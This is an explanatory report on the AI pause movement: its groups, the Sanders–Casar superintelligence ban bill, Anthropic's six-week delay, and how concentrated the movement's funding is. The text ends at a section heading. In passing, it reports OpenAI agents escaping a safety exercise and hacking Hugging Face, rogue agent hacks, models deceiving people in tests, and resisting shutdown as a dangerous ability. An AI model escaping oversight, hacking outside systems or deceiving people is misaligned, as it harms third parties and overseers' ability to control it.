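# How well AI pause advocacy would hold up after winning a pause: its money, members and allies

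## What pause advocates want, who they are, and what work a pause would leave

An AI pause is a binding halt or cap, imposed by law or treaty, on developing the most advanced AI systems. Most people who campaign for one fear superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, because nobody yet knows how to control it. Some of them want a temporary stop while safety research catches up, and others want a ban with no end date. Almost every proposal would let people keep using the chatbots and tools they already use.

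The demand became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading laboratory stopped. Members of Congress didn't take up the idea seriously until 2026, after several companies lost control of their systems that summer. In the best-known case, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. By late September, two lawmakers had written a bill to ban superintelligence. As of early December 2026, no country had enacted a pause.

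### The groups and their demands

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, is a mostly volunteer movement with chapters in several countries. It asks governments for a treaty under which an international agency would approve the training of powerful general AI systems only once their builders could show that the systems were safe. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, makes the same broad demand but is a separate organization with its own money, and it focuses on American voters and Congress.

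The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, spent two decades on the theory of controlling advanced AI before its leaders concluded that the theory would not be ready in time. It now argues for an international halt, and in November 2025 its researchers published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and track AI chips. ControlAI, based in London, briefs legislators individually and in person, and asks them to publicly support a ban on superintelligence. FLI had earlier requested a six-month pause. Its October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition that would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could proceed safely and the public strongly supported it.

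Stop the AI Race focuses on the companies. It has marched on the leading laboratories' San Francisco offices to ask each chief executive to promise to stop if the others verifiably stop too. StopAI, also in the Bay Area, wants a permanent ban and has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Humans First recruits on the populist right, arguing that people should stay in charge of the machines and the companies that own them.

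These pause groups mainly ask the public to support a pause or a ban. The wider AI safety field is much larger. It includes researchers who test models for dangerous abilities, policy institutes that draft standards, and safety teams inside the companies. Many of these people think a pause is unwise or unachievable. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the bill's sponsors deserved credit but that a more measured approach was necessary (*AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

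Support for a pause or ban extends beyond the pause groups. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants AI research and development to stop as soon as possible, though it mainly produces scenarios and models. AP's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff and a software engineer at Google DeepMind among the bill's supporters. But a pause would meet the pause groups' main demand, whereas a group that tests models would have plenty to do with or without one.

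### Four things that could be called a win

Campaigners, journalists and companies use the word "pause" for quite different events. Asking whom each one binds and who can end it helps distinguish them.

| Event | Whom it binds | How it can end | Nearest case in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Companies under one country's law | Repeal, a court ruling, or a condition in the law itself | The Sanders–Casar bill, not enacted |
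| Treaty | The states that join | Withdrawal or breach | Draft texts only |
| Voluntary delay | One company, by its own choice | The company changes its mind | Anthropic's delay of November |
| Local limit on data centers | Builders in one town, county or state | A local vote, or a builder who goes elsewhere | Local moratoriums on construction |

Only a statute or a treaty is a pause in the strict sense, and advocates win only when one is enacted. It would then still need to be enforced and renewed.

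A treaty would do the most but is the furthest off. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, raised the possibility of a global mechanism for slowing AI in June 2026. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, the company said that a pause could hold only if the leading laboratories all took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. It offered the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The main agreement, which Washington and Moscow signed in 1987, lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating. Its on-site inspections had ended in 2001.

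Local limits on data centers are at the other end. They draw unusual alliances. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser to Donald Trump, have both turned against data centers. But a county that refuses a data center does not stop a company from training a model on chips the company already owns elsewhere. In March 2026, Sanders proposed a national version, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would forbid building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed an AI safety law. Even that bill would limit only the growth of computing power and would not restrict training itself.

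### The Sanders–Casar bill

The most developed proposal for a statute is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on September 3, 2026 and released the text on September 23. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, but it is the best available guide to what the law might require if pause advocates won.

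The bill's permanent part is a ban on building or deploying artificial superintelligence, which it defines in two ways. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, one definition covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the other covers a system that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. Three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had included any system that could match human performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Matching human performance is a much lower bar than beating it, and some people would say that the best models of 2026 already do so. Since the definition changed this much between the summary and the bill, later amendments could change it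 again.

Another clause covers what the sponsors call superintelligence precursor characteristics. Roll Call lists three: the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar described the bill as banning systems that show these traits, but Stan, working from the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters a lot because researchers have caught existing models deceiving people in tests, so a ban on deceptive systems would cover products now on sale.

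The pause is the temporary part, and it applies to advanced AI systems, meaning those whose training takes 10^25 or more operations, the individual calculations a computer performs while it builds a model. One chip running at 10^15 operations a second, about the rated speed of an Nvidia H100, would take about 317 years to reach that total, but ten thousand running at full speed would take less than twelve days. By outside estimates, GPT-4 had already passed the threshold in 2023, so the pause would cover the next model from every leading laboratory but not small systems. Inspectors would also have to detect a training run that a large company could finish in two weeks.

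The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The department would have cabinet rank and an advisory board of outside experts. It would monitor the most advanced systems from design to retirement, and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built anyway. Companies would have to submit a plan before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it to the public. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

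The sponsors propose that violators face up to 20 years in prison, which they compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and that companies face a "corporate death penalty". The last clauses would have the department work with the State Department toward international agreements against superintelligence, and would make it US policy to use export controls for the same purpose.

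The pause would therefore end without a vote, while the ban would remain. Whoever certified that the department had its staff and rules would hold the power to restart advanced AI development. The fight would move from Congress to rulemaking, in which a US agency turns a statute into detailed obligations by publishing a draft, taking and answering public comments, issuing a final rule and then defending it in court. The rules would determine what a development plan must contain, how much evidence of safety earns an approval, and how many weeks the department has to reply. If they were lenient, the pause would end with very little to replace it. The president would choose the secretary who set these rules. Roll Call reports that President Trump told the United Nations in the week of the bill's release that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

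The end condition would also require advocates to press for the department's funding while opposing a rushed launch. Read literally, the condition means that the pause never ends if the department never fills its posts, but then nobody is there to detect a breach. A company prepared to cheat would be content to see the department underfunded, while one that preferred to obey would want it running as soon as possible, with few rules.

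The groups would also disagree about whether they had won. The pause would end when a regulator opened, but PauseAI wants training to wait until safety is demonstrated, FLI wants it to wait for scientific agreement and public consent, and StopAI wants it never to resume. When the department published its rules, some supporters of the bill would see the system working as designed, while others would see the pause they had fought for end because of an administrative step.

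### Anthropic's voluntary delay

On November 30, 2026, two months after the bill appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, a delay that many headlines also called a pause. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast body of data. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the reasons were to better secure the model's weights (the files that contain everything it has learned) and to improve alignment (the match between a model's behavior and what people intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

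Amodei also rejected what the pause groups want. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he still thinks stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first and because he believes safe development is possible. In the same essay, he asked for laws that would block the training or deployment of models past certain thresholds of ability unless safety and security had improved to match. This is not obviously different from a conditional pause. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the rest of his legislative program, including risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators stationed inside the companies, and a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their own successors. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*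 (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. Legislators who wanted to act without passing a ban could adopt this program, and the pause groups would then have to decide whether to treat it as a win or as a substitute for one.

Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave the AI Futures Project's view that bringing the risk down to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. That is far more than the US lead over China allows, so it would probably need an international deal. Six weeks is a lot to give up to a rival, but it is a small fraction of the time the project thinks is needed, and rivals keep working in the meantime.

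Anthropic has made a second commitment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research, and Amodei would like the whole industry to wait 60 to 90. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested 14-day and 60-day waits using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up AI research. The 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126. The delays are no longer than this because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Both results depend on assumptions about the pace of automated research that nobody has been able to test. But Gould and Bostock compare the delays with Amodei's own goal of an extra year or two, and they fall so far short that modest errors in the model would not make up the difference.

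Anthropic had gone public on November 19, and its shares rose on news of the delay, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day of trading proves little about what investors thought. But if they did welcome the delay, it is poor evidence of how the company would behave under a pause that cost it a great deal.

AI companies have made such promises before. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, announcing the bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, listed pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their systems outran their safeguards, and said that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to honor them. That was a little unfair, because a day earlier Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, had reported that Anthropic stopped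 training unreleased models for several weeks after incidents in July. Anthropic was the second leading laboratory to disclose such a stop. But the companies chose when to begin and end these stops, and the public learned of Anthropic's only afterward.

### The work that a win would leave

If Congress passed the Sanders–Casar bill, or something close to it, people would still have to do at least six kinds of work to keep the law effective.

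The most basic task is monitoring compliance. Someone has to find out whether a company has trained a system past the threshold, using the company's filings, records of chips and electricity, or employees willing to talk. Companies do not always know what their own systems are doing. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July. Advocates cannot inspect a data center, but they can protect whistleblowers, publish what they learn and embarrass an agency that ignores violations.

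Inspectors have to be paid, but in the United States a law that creates a department does not by itself fund it. Congress sets the funding each year, in committees that few voters follow. Cutting the inspection budget would be the quietest way to end a pause in practice, because the law would stay on the books and no legislator would have to vote to repeal it.

A pause would also bring requests for exemptions, likely from the armed forces and from medical researchers, who would have a sympathetic case. Casar stressed that his bill would not stop all AI, and he spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. Each request would look reasonable on its own, and someone involved in the decision would need to be able to say how much computing power the exemption would allow.

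Companies would sue. They could argue that the definitions are too vague to enforce or that the department had exceeded its powers. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Companies could also ask a court to order the department to issue its rules sooner, because under this bill every month without rules prolongs the pause. Defending against these suits would take lawyers and expert witnesses, probably for years.

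Renewal is a fifth task. Some laws carry a sunset clause, which ends them on a set date unless legislators vote to keep them. The Sanders–Casar pause ends on an event instead of a date, but it too would lapse unless advocates had built the case for continuing it. Any later Congress could also repeal the pause, or even a permanent ban, by ordinary legislation.

Last, a foreign government might go ahead with AI development. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. A credible report of a large training run in China would strengthen their case even if it was inaccurate, and advocates would need technical staff who could judge it within days. The report could also split the advocates' own allies. Lifland wants the United States to pause first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then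 negotiate hard. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead, which MIRI and PauseAI would find hard to accept.

Little of this work resembles what the pause groups do now. They hold marches, gather signatures, brief legislators and explain to the public why superintelligence is dangerous. The work after enactment calls for budget analysts, litigators and engineers, and for patience with proceedings that seldom make the news. It is unclear whether groups formed to win a pause could also maintain one.

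Pause advocates might be weaker just after the vote for a pause than just before it. Donors who gave to get a law passed may think the job is done and turn to another cause. Members who joined out of alarm may leave once the alarm subsides. Coalition partners, such as unions with their own disputes with the AI companies, may stop fighting if a side settlement gives them what they wanted. And if one political party claims credit for the pause, the other has a motive to undo it.

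## Who pays for the advocacy, and what a pause would do to the donors

Pause advocacy costs very little, and a few donors pay for most of it. PauseAI reported receiving about €715,000 between its start in 2023 and December 2025. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave €423,000 of that. Greg Colbourn, a private donor, gave €95,000, and Conjointly, a market-research company, gave €83,000. Two grant programs also contributed, with €46,000 from Lightspeed Grants and €9,500 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. All other donors together gave about €58,500.

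### How much depends on one donor

FLI's share comes to 59%. The effective number of donors also takes the other donors' shares into account. It is one divided by the sum of the squares of each donor's share of the income. With ten equal donors, each share would be 0.1, the squares would add up to 0.1, and the effective number would be 10. For PauseAI, the squares are 0.350 for FLI, 0.018 for Colbourn, 0.013 for Conjointly, 0.004 for Lightspeed and almost nothing for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. They add up to about 0.385, which gives 2.6 effective donors. If the €58,500 from unnamed sources all came from one person, the number would fall only to 2.55.

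The figure of 2.6 slightly overstates how widely PauseAI's funding is spread. A group with 2.6 equal donors would lose 38% of its income if one of them left, but PauseAI would lose 59% if FLI did. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main funder behind both Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so those two count as one independent source.

In their mid-2026 funding appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes wrote that PauseAI needed $300,000 a year to survive and that its funds would last until October. All the donors other than FLI had given about $330,000 in nearly three years, enough to cover about thirteen months at $300,000 a year. With about $1 million a year, da Rui and Fournes wrote, they would hire a fundraising director so that PauseAI would be "never again one grant away from closing".

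They also wrote that PauseAI had done everything since 2023 on less than $600,000, which is hard to reconcile with €715,000, or about $800,000 at the exchange rates of those years. Part of the gap is money PauseAI had received but not yet spent, since it still had four months of funds. Four months at the survival rate would cost only $100,000, but PauseAI had hired an executive team and several country organizers since December 2025 and was probably spending faster than that. It also passes money on to volunteers and national chapters, and the lower figure may leave some of this out. The accounts of the Dutch foundation behind the movement should explain the difference. According to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, the foundation was due to report on its first accounting period, February 2024 to December 2025, by the middle of 2026.

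It is unclear how PauseAI's finances fared after October. On November 25, Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, still described grassroots groups as very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety, and wrote that new money would be useful within weeks. This survey is partly an appeal for funding, since Gates used to run a grassroots group and the organizations wrote most of their own entries. But it suggests that no large donor had ended the shortage for the groups as a whole.

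PauseAI could once have lost every donor and carried on as a volunteer network. In an older list of funding scenarios, it reported about €90,000 in the bank and almost no fixed costs, because nearly everyone worked for free. Paid organizers later let it run campaigns in a dozen countries at once, but it then had a payroll to meet. Costs would rise again after a win, because the work would need litigators and engineers who can judge a training run, and they are harder to recruit as volunteers than marchers are.

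Small donations don't yet come close to covering this. In one December appeal, PauseAI sought €21,000, which other donors had promised to match, to pay stipends to at least ten volunteers in 2026. Even with the match, that would cover about two months of PauseAI's survival budget. The French chapter, however, is self-sustaining and has staff on its own payroll, according to da Rui and Fournes.

PauseAI is also not set up to save for a long defense of a pause. The foundation's policy is to hold no more capital than its planned activities reasonably require. It could probably count several years of work after enactment as a planned activity, but it would have to plan that work before winning a pause, then persuade donors to fund it even though it might never be needed.

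### The British and American groups

PauseAI's chapters are becoming separate legal bodies that raise their own money. In principle this spreads the risk, since one failed grant no longer threatens all of them. In Britain it has so far moved the risk onto a smaller organization. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the chapter's director, Joseph Miller, wrote that it cost about £100,000 a year to run, and that PauseAI's international body had paid all of this but could do so only until the end of June 2026. In an appeal for core funding, PauseAI UK said it had enough money for about three months, even at minimal spending.

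PauseAI US has always raised its own funds. In the fundraising post *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, it projected a budget of $440,000 for the year and aimed to raise $1 million in 2026, partly to build a reserve and partly to hire beyond its staff of three. Its largest known recent grant also comes from the Future of Life Institute, whose *PauseAI US* (2026) gives the amount as $200,000, for building public awareness and community engagement.

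| Group | Money | Largest known source | That source's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | About €715,000 received, 2023–2025 | FLI | 59% |
| PauseAI UK | About £100,000 a year in costs | PauseAI, until mid-2026 | All of it |
| PauseAI US | $440,000 projected budget | FLI | 45%, if it spends the grant in one year |

While PauseAI provided 100% of the British chapter's money and FLI provided 59% of PauseAI's, a change of mind at FLI could have cut three budgets that look independent.

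PauseAI and PauseAI US share a name as well as a donor. In the comments on PauseAI's appeal, Dave Kasten, an AI safety worker, wrote that he would give PauseAI US nothing while Holly Elmore led it, because of her personal attacks on people in the field. He would also give nothing to the international PauseAI while it kept the same name and, in his view, understated how closely the two had been linked. Another commenter wanted a group that would not soon be "inundated with Anthropic money", and thought PauseAI US might suit him because Elmore condemns working for Anthropic. Her stance makes it less likely that AI company staff will ever pay for much of the group's budget, but it also closes off the largest new source of money in the field.

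### Who funds the Future of Life Institute

FLI got most of its own money from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In 2021, he gave it cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a machine-written reference page. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists the rest of its early support as some 1,500 donations between 2014 and 2022, $1.9 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

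Most of PauseAI's income therefore probably came originally from cryptocurrency that Buterin gave FLI. He can't take the gift back, so FLI could still make grants from what it has if he lost his fortune or turned against a pause. But FLI's leaders could stop the funding. If they decided that a new regulator met the conditions for lifting a prohibition set out in FLI's 2025 statement and PauseAI disagreed, PauseAI would have to oppose the end of the pause without its main donor.

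Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety, but it is not among the donors PauseAI has named. It made grants to FLI before the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and it supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute when that group still did mainly technical research. These grants are weak evidence that it would fund a pause campaign today, though it could easily afford one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, Coefficient gave over $400 million in 2025 and planned to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. PauseAI's survival budget is 0.03% of $1 billion.

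Da Rui and Fournes attribute the reluctance to a common view in AI safety that a mass movement is either not very useful or too hard to build. *We need unhobbled donors*, another appeal from 2026, makes the related complaint that few funders will take risky bets and put their names to public campaigns. Funding a march on an AI company can be more awkward for a wealthy donor than funding a research institute, because the donor may have to explain it to friends who work at the company.

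### AI company wealth and the Anthropic listing

In 2017, donors worldwide gave about $9 million for AI safety, by 80,000 Hours' count. Much of the growth since then has come from people with stakes in AI companies, and donors expect much of the next money to come from the companies' own staff. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient's staff expected about $1 billion of their 2026 AI grants to come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and was an early investor in Anthropic. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, and his policy has been to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safe. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, though the pledge isn't legally binding.

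Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes, assuming that both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) takes this projection from an interview with Semafor. 80,000 Hours cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year from Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation alone. Both figures are models of what rich people might do, and AI safety would get only part of the money. But even 0.25% of Berger's figure would be $100 million a year, far more than the pause groups have ever had.

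Stan's article also warns that if Coefficient's future money comes from AI shares, independent scrutiny of the AI companies becomes "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Coefficient had given $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate OpenAI's own agents after the Hugging Face break-in. Stan was writing about research and investigation, but the argument applies more strongly to groups that want to stop the companies from building their next product.

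Half of Berger's condition has since come true. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The sale raised $81.3 billion, breaking the record of $75 billion that SpaceX set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed the first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when US stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

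Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at a value of $1.5 trillion, so the public bought only about 5% of the company. Founders, staff and earlier investors still hold nearly all the rest, and much of the hoped-for giving depends on what their shares are worth when they sell them. After most US listings, insiders must wait up to six months before selling. If the usual 180-day limit applies to Anthropic's staff, they can't sell freely until mid-May 2027. If a pause became likely before then, their wealth would still be in the company.

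### What a fall in AI shares would do

Correlated funding loss happens when one cause reduces many donors' wealth at once. The effective number of donors doesn't measure this risk, because it is calculated only from the size of each gift. Ten Anthropic employees who give equal amounts count as ten donors, even though a fall in the company's share price could make all ten cut back.

A standard formula from statistics corrects for this. If the giving of *N* equal donors has a correlation of *r*, where 0 means that they vary independently and 1 means that they always move together, the budget is only as steady as it would be with *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent donors. At a correlation of 0.5, ten donors are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to only 2.0. Recruiting more donors from the staff of the same company therefore increases a group's budget but, after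 the first few, barely makes it steadier.

The number of funders can also be misleading. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running list of who gives what, notes that some money appears in more than one row because funders often give through one another.

To illustrate how a crash could affect a group's budget, suppose that 60% of the budget comes from donors who hold 70% of their wealth in AI shares. If the shares fall by 80% and the donors cut their giving in proportion to their losses, each donor loses 56% of their wealth (70% × 80%) and the group loses about 34% of its budget (60% × 56%).

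| Illustrative case | Budget from AI-rich donors | Their wealth in AI shares | Fall in shares | Budget lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60% | 70% | 80% | 34% |
| Donors sell half their AI shares first | 60% | 35% | 80% | 17% |
| Milder fall | 60% | 70% | 30% | 13% |
| A group with PauseAI's past donors | 8% | 70% | 80% | 4% |

The last row counts only the two grant programs that Tallinn backs, and the 70% is an assumption about him. The row also treats FLI as unexposed, which depends on how FLI has invested Buterin's gift. Still, the contrast is large. PauseAI would currently lose far more if FLI changed its mind than if AI shares collapsed. It has little exposure to AI wealth because so little of its funding has come from there. A pause group that raised the Anthropic money would be much richer and would move from the bottom row of the table toward the top.

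There is some basis for considering an 80% fall. In a question written for an October strategy meeting, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asked how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals were to lose 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported getting an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's model, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were heavily exposed. These were all informal judgments, and the question covered crashes from any cause.

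### Would a pause cause the fall?

Investors might not mind a pause much. Under most proposals, Anthropic and OpenAI would go on earning from their existing models while saving what they now spend on training new ones. A pause would also keep competitors from overtaking whichever companies are ahead.

How much a pause would hurt the donors depends a lot on how much of today's share price is a bet on superintelligence. Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion and investors see a 10% chance that superintelligence will make it worth $10 trillion. That chance accounts for $1 trillion of the price, and without it the company would be worth about $560 billion, a fall of 63%. If investors see only a 2% chance, the fall would be 12%. Nobody can tell from a share price what odds investors actually assume. But a temporary pause would only delay the gains from superintelligence, while the Sanders–Casar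 bill would also ban it permanently, so the bill would probably do more damage to the donors than a pause alone.

If Chinese companies kept training while American ones stopped, customers would also have a reason to switch, and the American companies would lose revenue as well as the future gains they had hoped for. A treaty that bound both countries would prevent that loss.

Share prices move on expectations, so most of the fall would come before Congress voted, in the weeks when the bill's chances rose. Donors could be poorer just as the campaign entered its hardest stretch, and advocates would still have to defend the law afterward. If the bill failed, prices would recover and the donors might lose little.

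Donors who see this coming can sell their shares or give them away first. Someone who moves shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money already committed to charity, can have the fund sell them, which protects the proceeds from a crash. Many AI company employees are likely to do this anyway for the tax deduction. But in the United States, charities that can receive deductible gifts face limits on lobbying legislators. Those that choose to be judged by their spending may spend at most $1 million a year on it, however large they are. Lawsuits, published research and comments on an agency's draft rules don't count toward that limit. So money in these funds could pay for monitoring, rulemaking and lawsuits after a win, but it could do much less to defend the new department's budget in Congress or to fight a repeal.

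Even a crash would leave donors with plenty of money, but pause groups could still lose their grants. If Berger's $40 billion a year shrank by 80%, the remaining $8 billion would be more than 2,000 times the $3.5 million a year with which da Rui and Fournes say PauseAI could expand on every front. But people who have just lost half their money tend not to cut all their grants equally. They keep the ones they care about most and drop the ones they were unsure of, and few large donors have been sure about pause groups. Tallinn has cited cryptocurrency prices and a shortage of ready cash among the limits on his own giving, which suggests that market conditions can constrain even a committed donor with a large fortune.

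Buterin, the cryptocurrency investor Jacob Eliosoff and others made their money outside AI companies. That makes them useful donors if a pause shrinks AI fortunes, though cryptocurrency fell along with technology shares in 2022 and could do so again. A commenter on Chen's questions had talked to Anthropic employees who seemed to think an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy. The commenter did not know whether that was true, but if it is, almost every donor's money is at risk.

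In a stronger reply on Chen's list, a commenter suggested that losing the money in a crash may not matter, because funding would be worth much less in that world. This would make sense if AI shares collapsed because the technology had stalled, since superintelligence would be further off and there would be less to pause. But a pause could also bring shares down while the technology was advancing as fast as ever, and that is the case pause advocates most need to plan for. The companies would know how to build the next model and only a law would stop them, so money for inspectors, lawyers and budget fights would be worth more than it is now.

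Some advocates would rather not save for the work after a pause is enacted. *We need unhobbled donors* argues for spending right away, because money can buy things in 2026 that it can't in 2028. This is probably right for a group trying to win a pause. But the later work then depends on donors being willing and able to give again, after the pause may have cost them most of their wealth.

### Donors who want regulation but not a pause

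Even if a donor's shares held their value, the donor could still refuse to pay for a pause. Many AI company employees sincerely believe that their employer should keep building, under stricter rules, as does Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. This position also protects the value of their shares, and an outsider can't tell how much that influences their belief.

Election spending in 2026 is the best evidence of what such donors will support. By mid-October, AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates from both parties (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*), 160 times PauseAI's annual survival budget. The donors included a researcher at OpenAI and one at Redwood. Guardrails Alliance, a group that tech workers support, had raised $11.7 million between its super PAC, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, and its nonprofit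 arm.

Hardly any of this money was for a pause. The donors who spoke to Curi feared that industry money would frighten candidates into silence. They said neither party loyalty nor particular policies were their main reason for giving. Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, started giving when he saw how much the AI industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, was raising. He had watched the cryptocurrency industry sway candidates in 2024 and did not want the AI industry to do the same. Donors with this motive might lose interest if the AI industry stopped spending. They might also return quickly if it started again, which could help defend a pause.

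Public First, a political group that backs AI regulation, is the clearest case of company money on the safety side. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the group in February 2026. In October the company gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Wiener, a California state senator, wrote the state's 2025 law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans but doesn't restrict what they may build.

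Public First puts its own spending at $63 million, more than Curi's total for the entire safety side. Both figures could be right. Curi's total counts spending on races and stops in mid-October, before the last and most expensive weeks of the campaign. A political nonprofit also pays for staff, polling and issue advertisements, much of which it does not have to report to the Federal Election Commission, and spending on state races appears in state records. When a nonprofit gives to a super PAC that then buys advertisements, adding up both organizations' spending counts the same money twice. Federal filings alone can't confirm the $63 million, so it is safest to treat it as Public First's account of everything it paid for.

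After a pause became law, a group with Anthropic's backing would have good reason to fund some of the work. Public First could support a well-staffed regulator, more inspectors and skilled evaluators, all of which fit what Amodei has asked for. But under the Sanders–Casar bill, anyone who pressed for the new department to open quickly would also be pressing for the pause to end quickly, and could do so in good faith, citing safety. Pause advocates who relied on the same donors would find it awkward to object. They would be in a stronger position with donors who held no shares that stood to gain from a restart.

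Coefficient has no products to sell, but it isn't free of the problem. Curi says it has close ties to many top AI executives, especially at Anthropic. If most of its new money came from Anthropic's staff, it might never need to refuse a pause group outright, because it could find other grants more promising, as it seems to have done so far.

### The industry's money

The companies' side has also had trouble with a few large donors. Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Hashim and Irwin attribute this partly to anger among OpenAI's staff, which led Brockman to withdraw a planned second gift of $25 million. Conway's spokesman said Conway regretted giving. By mid-October, the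 super PAC had spent only $28.4 million, including $8.2 million against one congressional candidate in New York, and it and its affiliates still had more than $20 million in cash.

Pause advocates can take some comfort that employees at an AI company stopped a gift worth about eighty times PauseAI's yearly survival budget. But Brockman and Conway held back when no pause was in force and the industry was unpopular. A pause would change what they have at stake. If repealing the pause raised Anthropic's value by just 1%, its shareholders would gain about $15 billion, more than 500 times what Leading the Future had spent by October. A crash in AI shares would shrink both sides' fortunes, but only the owners of AI companies could treat political spending as an investment. Hashim and Irwin expect Leading the Future to regroup for 2028, probably as a more partisan operation. A pause enacted in 2027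 would then face the group's spending in the next national election.

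## How many members the groups have and what those members do

Pause groups are unlikely ever to match the AI industry's money, so much of their influence depends on how many people will act for them. Claims about the movement's size often combine people who agree with it in a poll, people who add their names to a list, people who show up in person, and people who organize others. A poll or a long list of names may be enough to persuade a legislator to vote for a pause, but defending the law for years afterward would depend mostly on the organizers, who are by far the smallest group.

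### From poll answers to organizers

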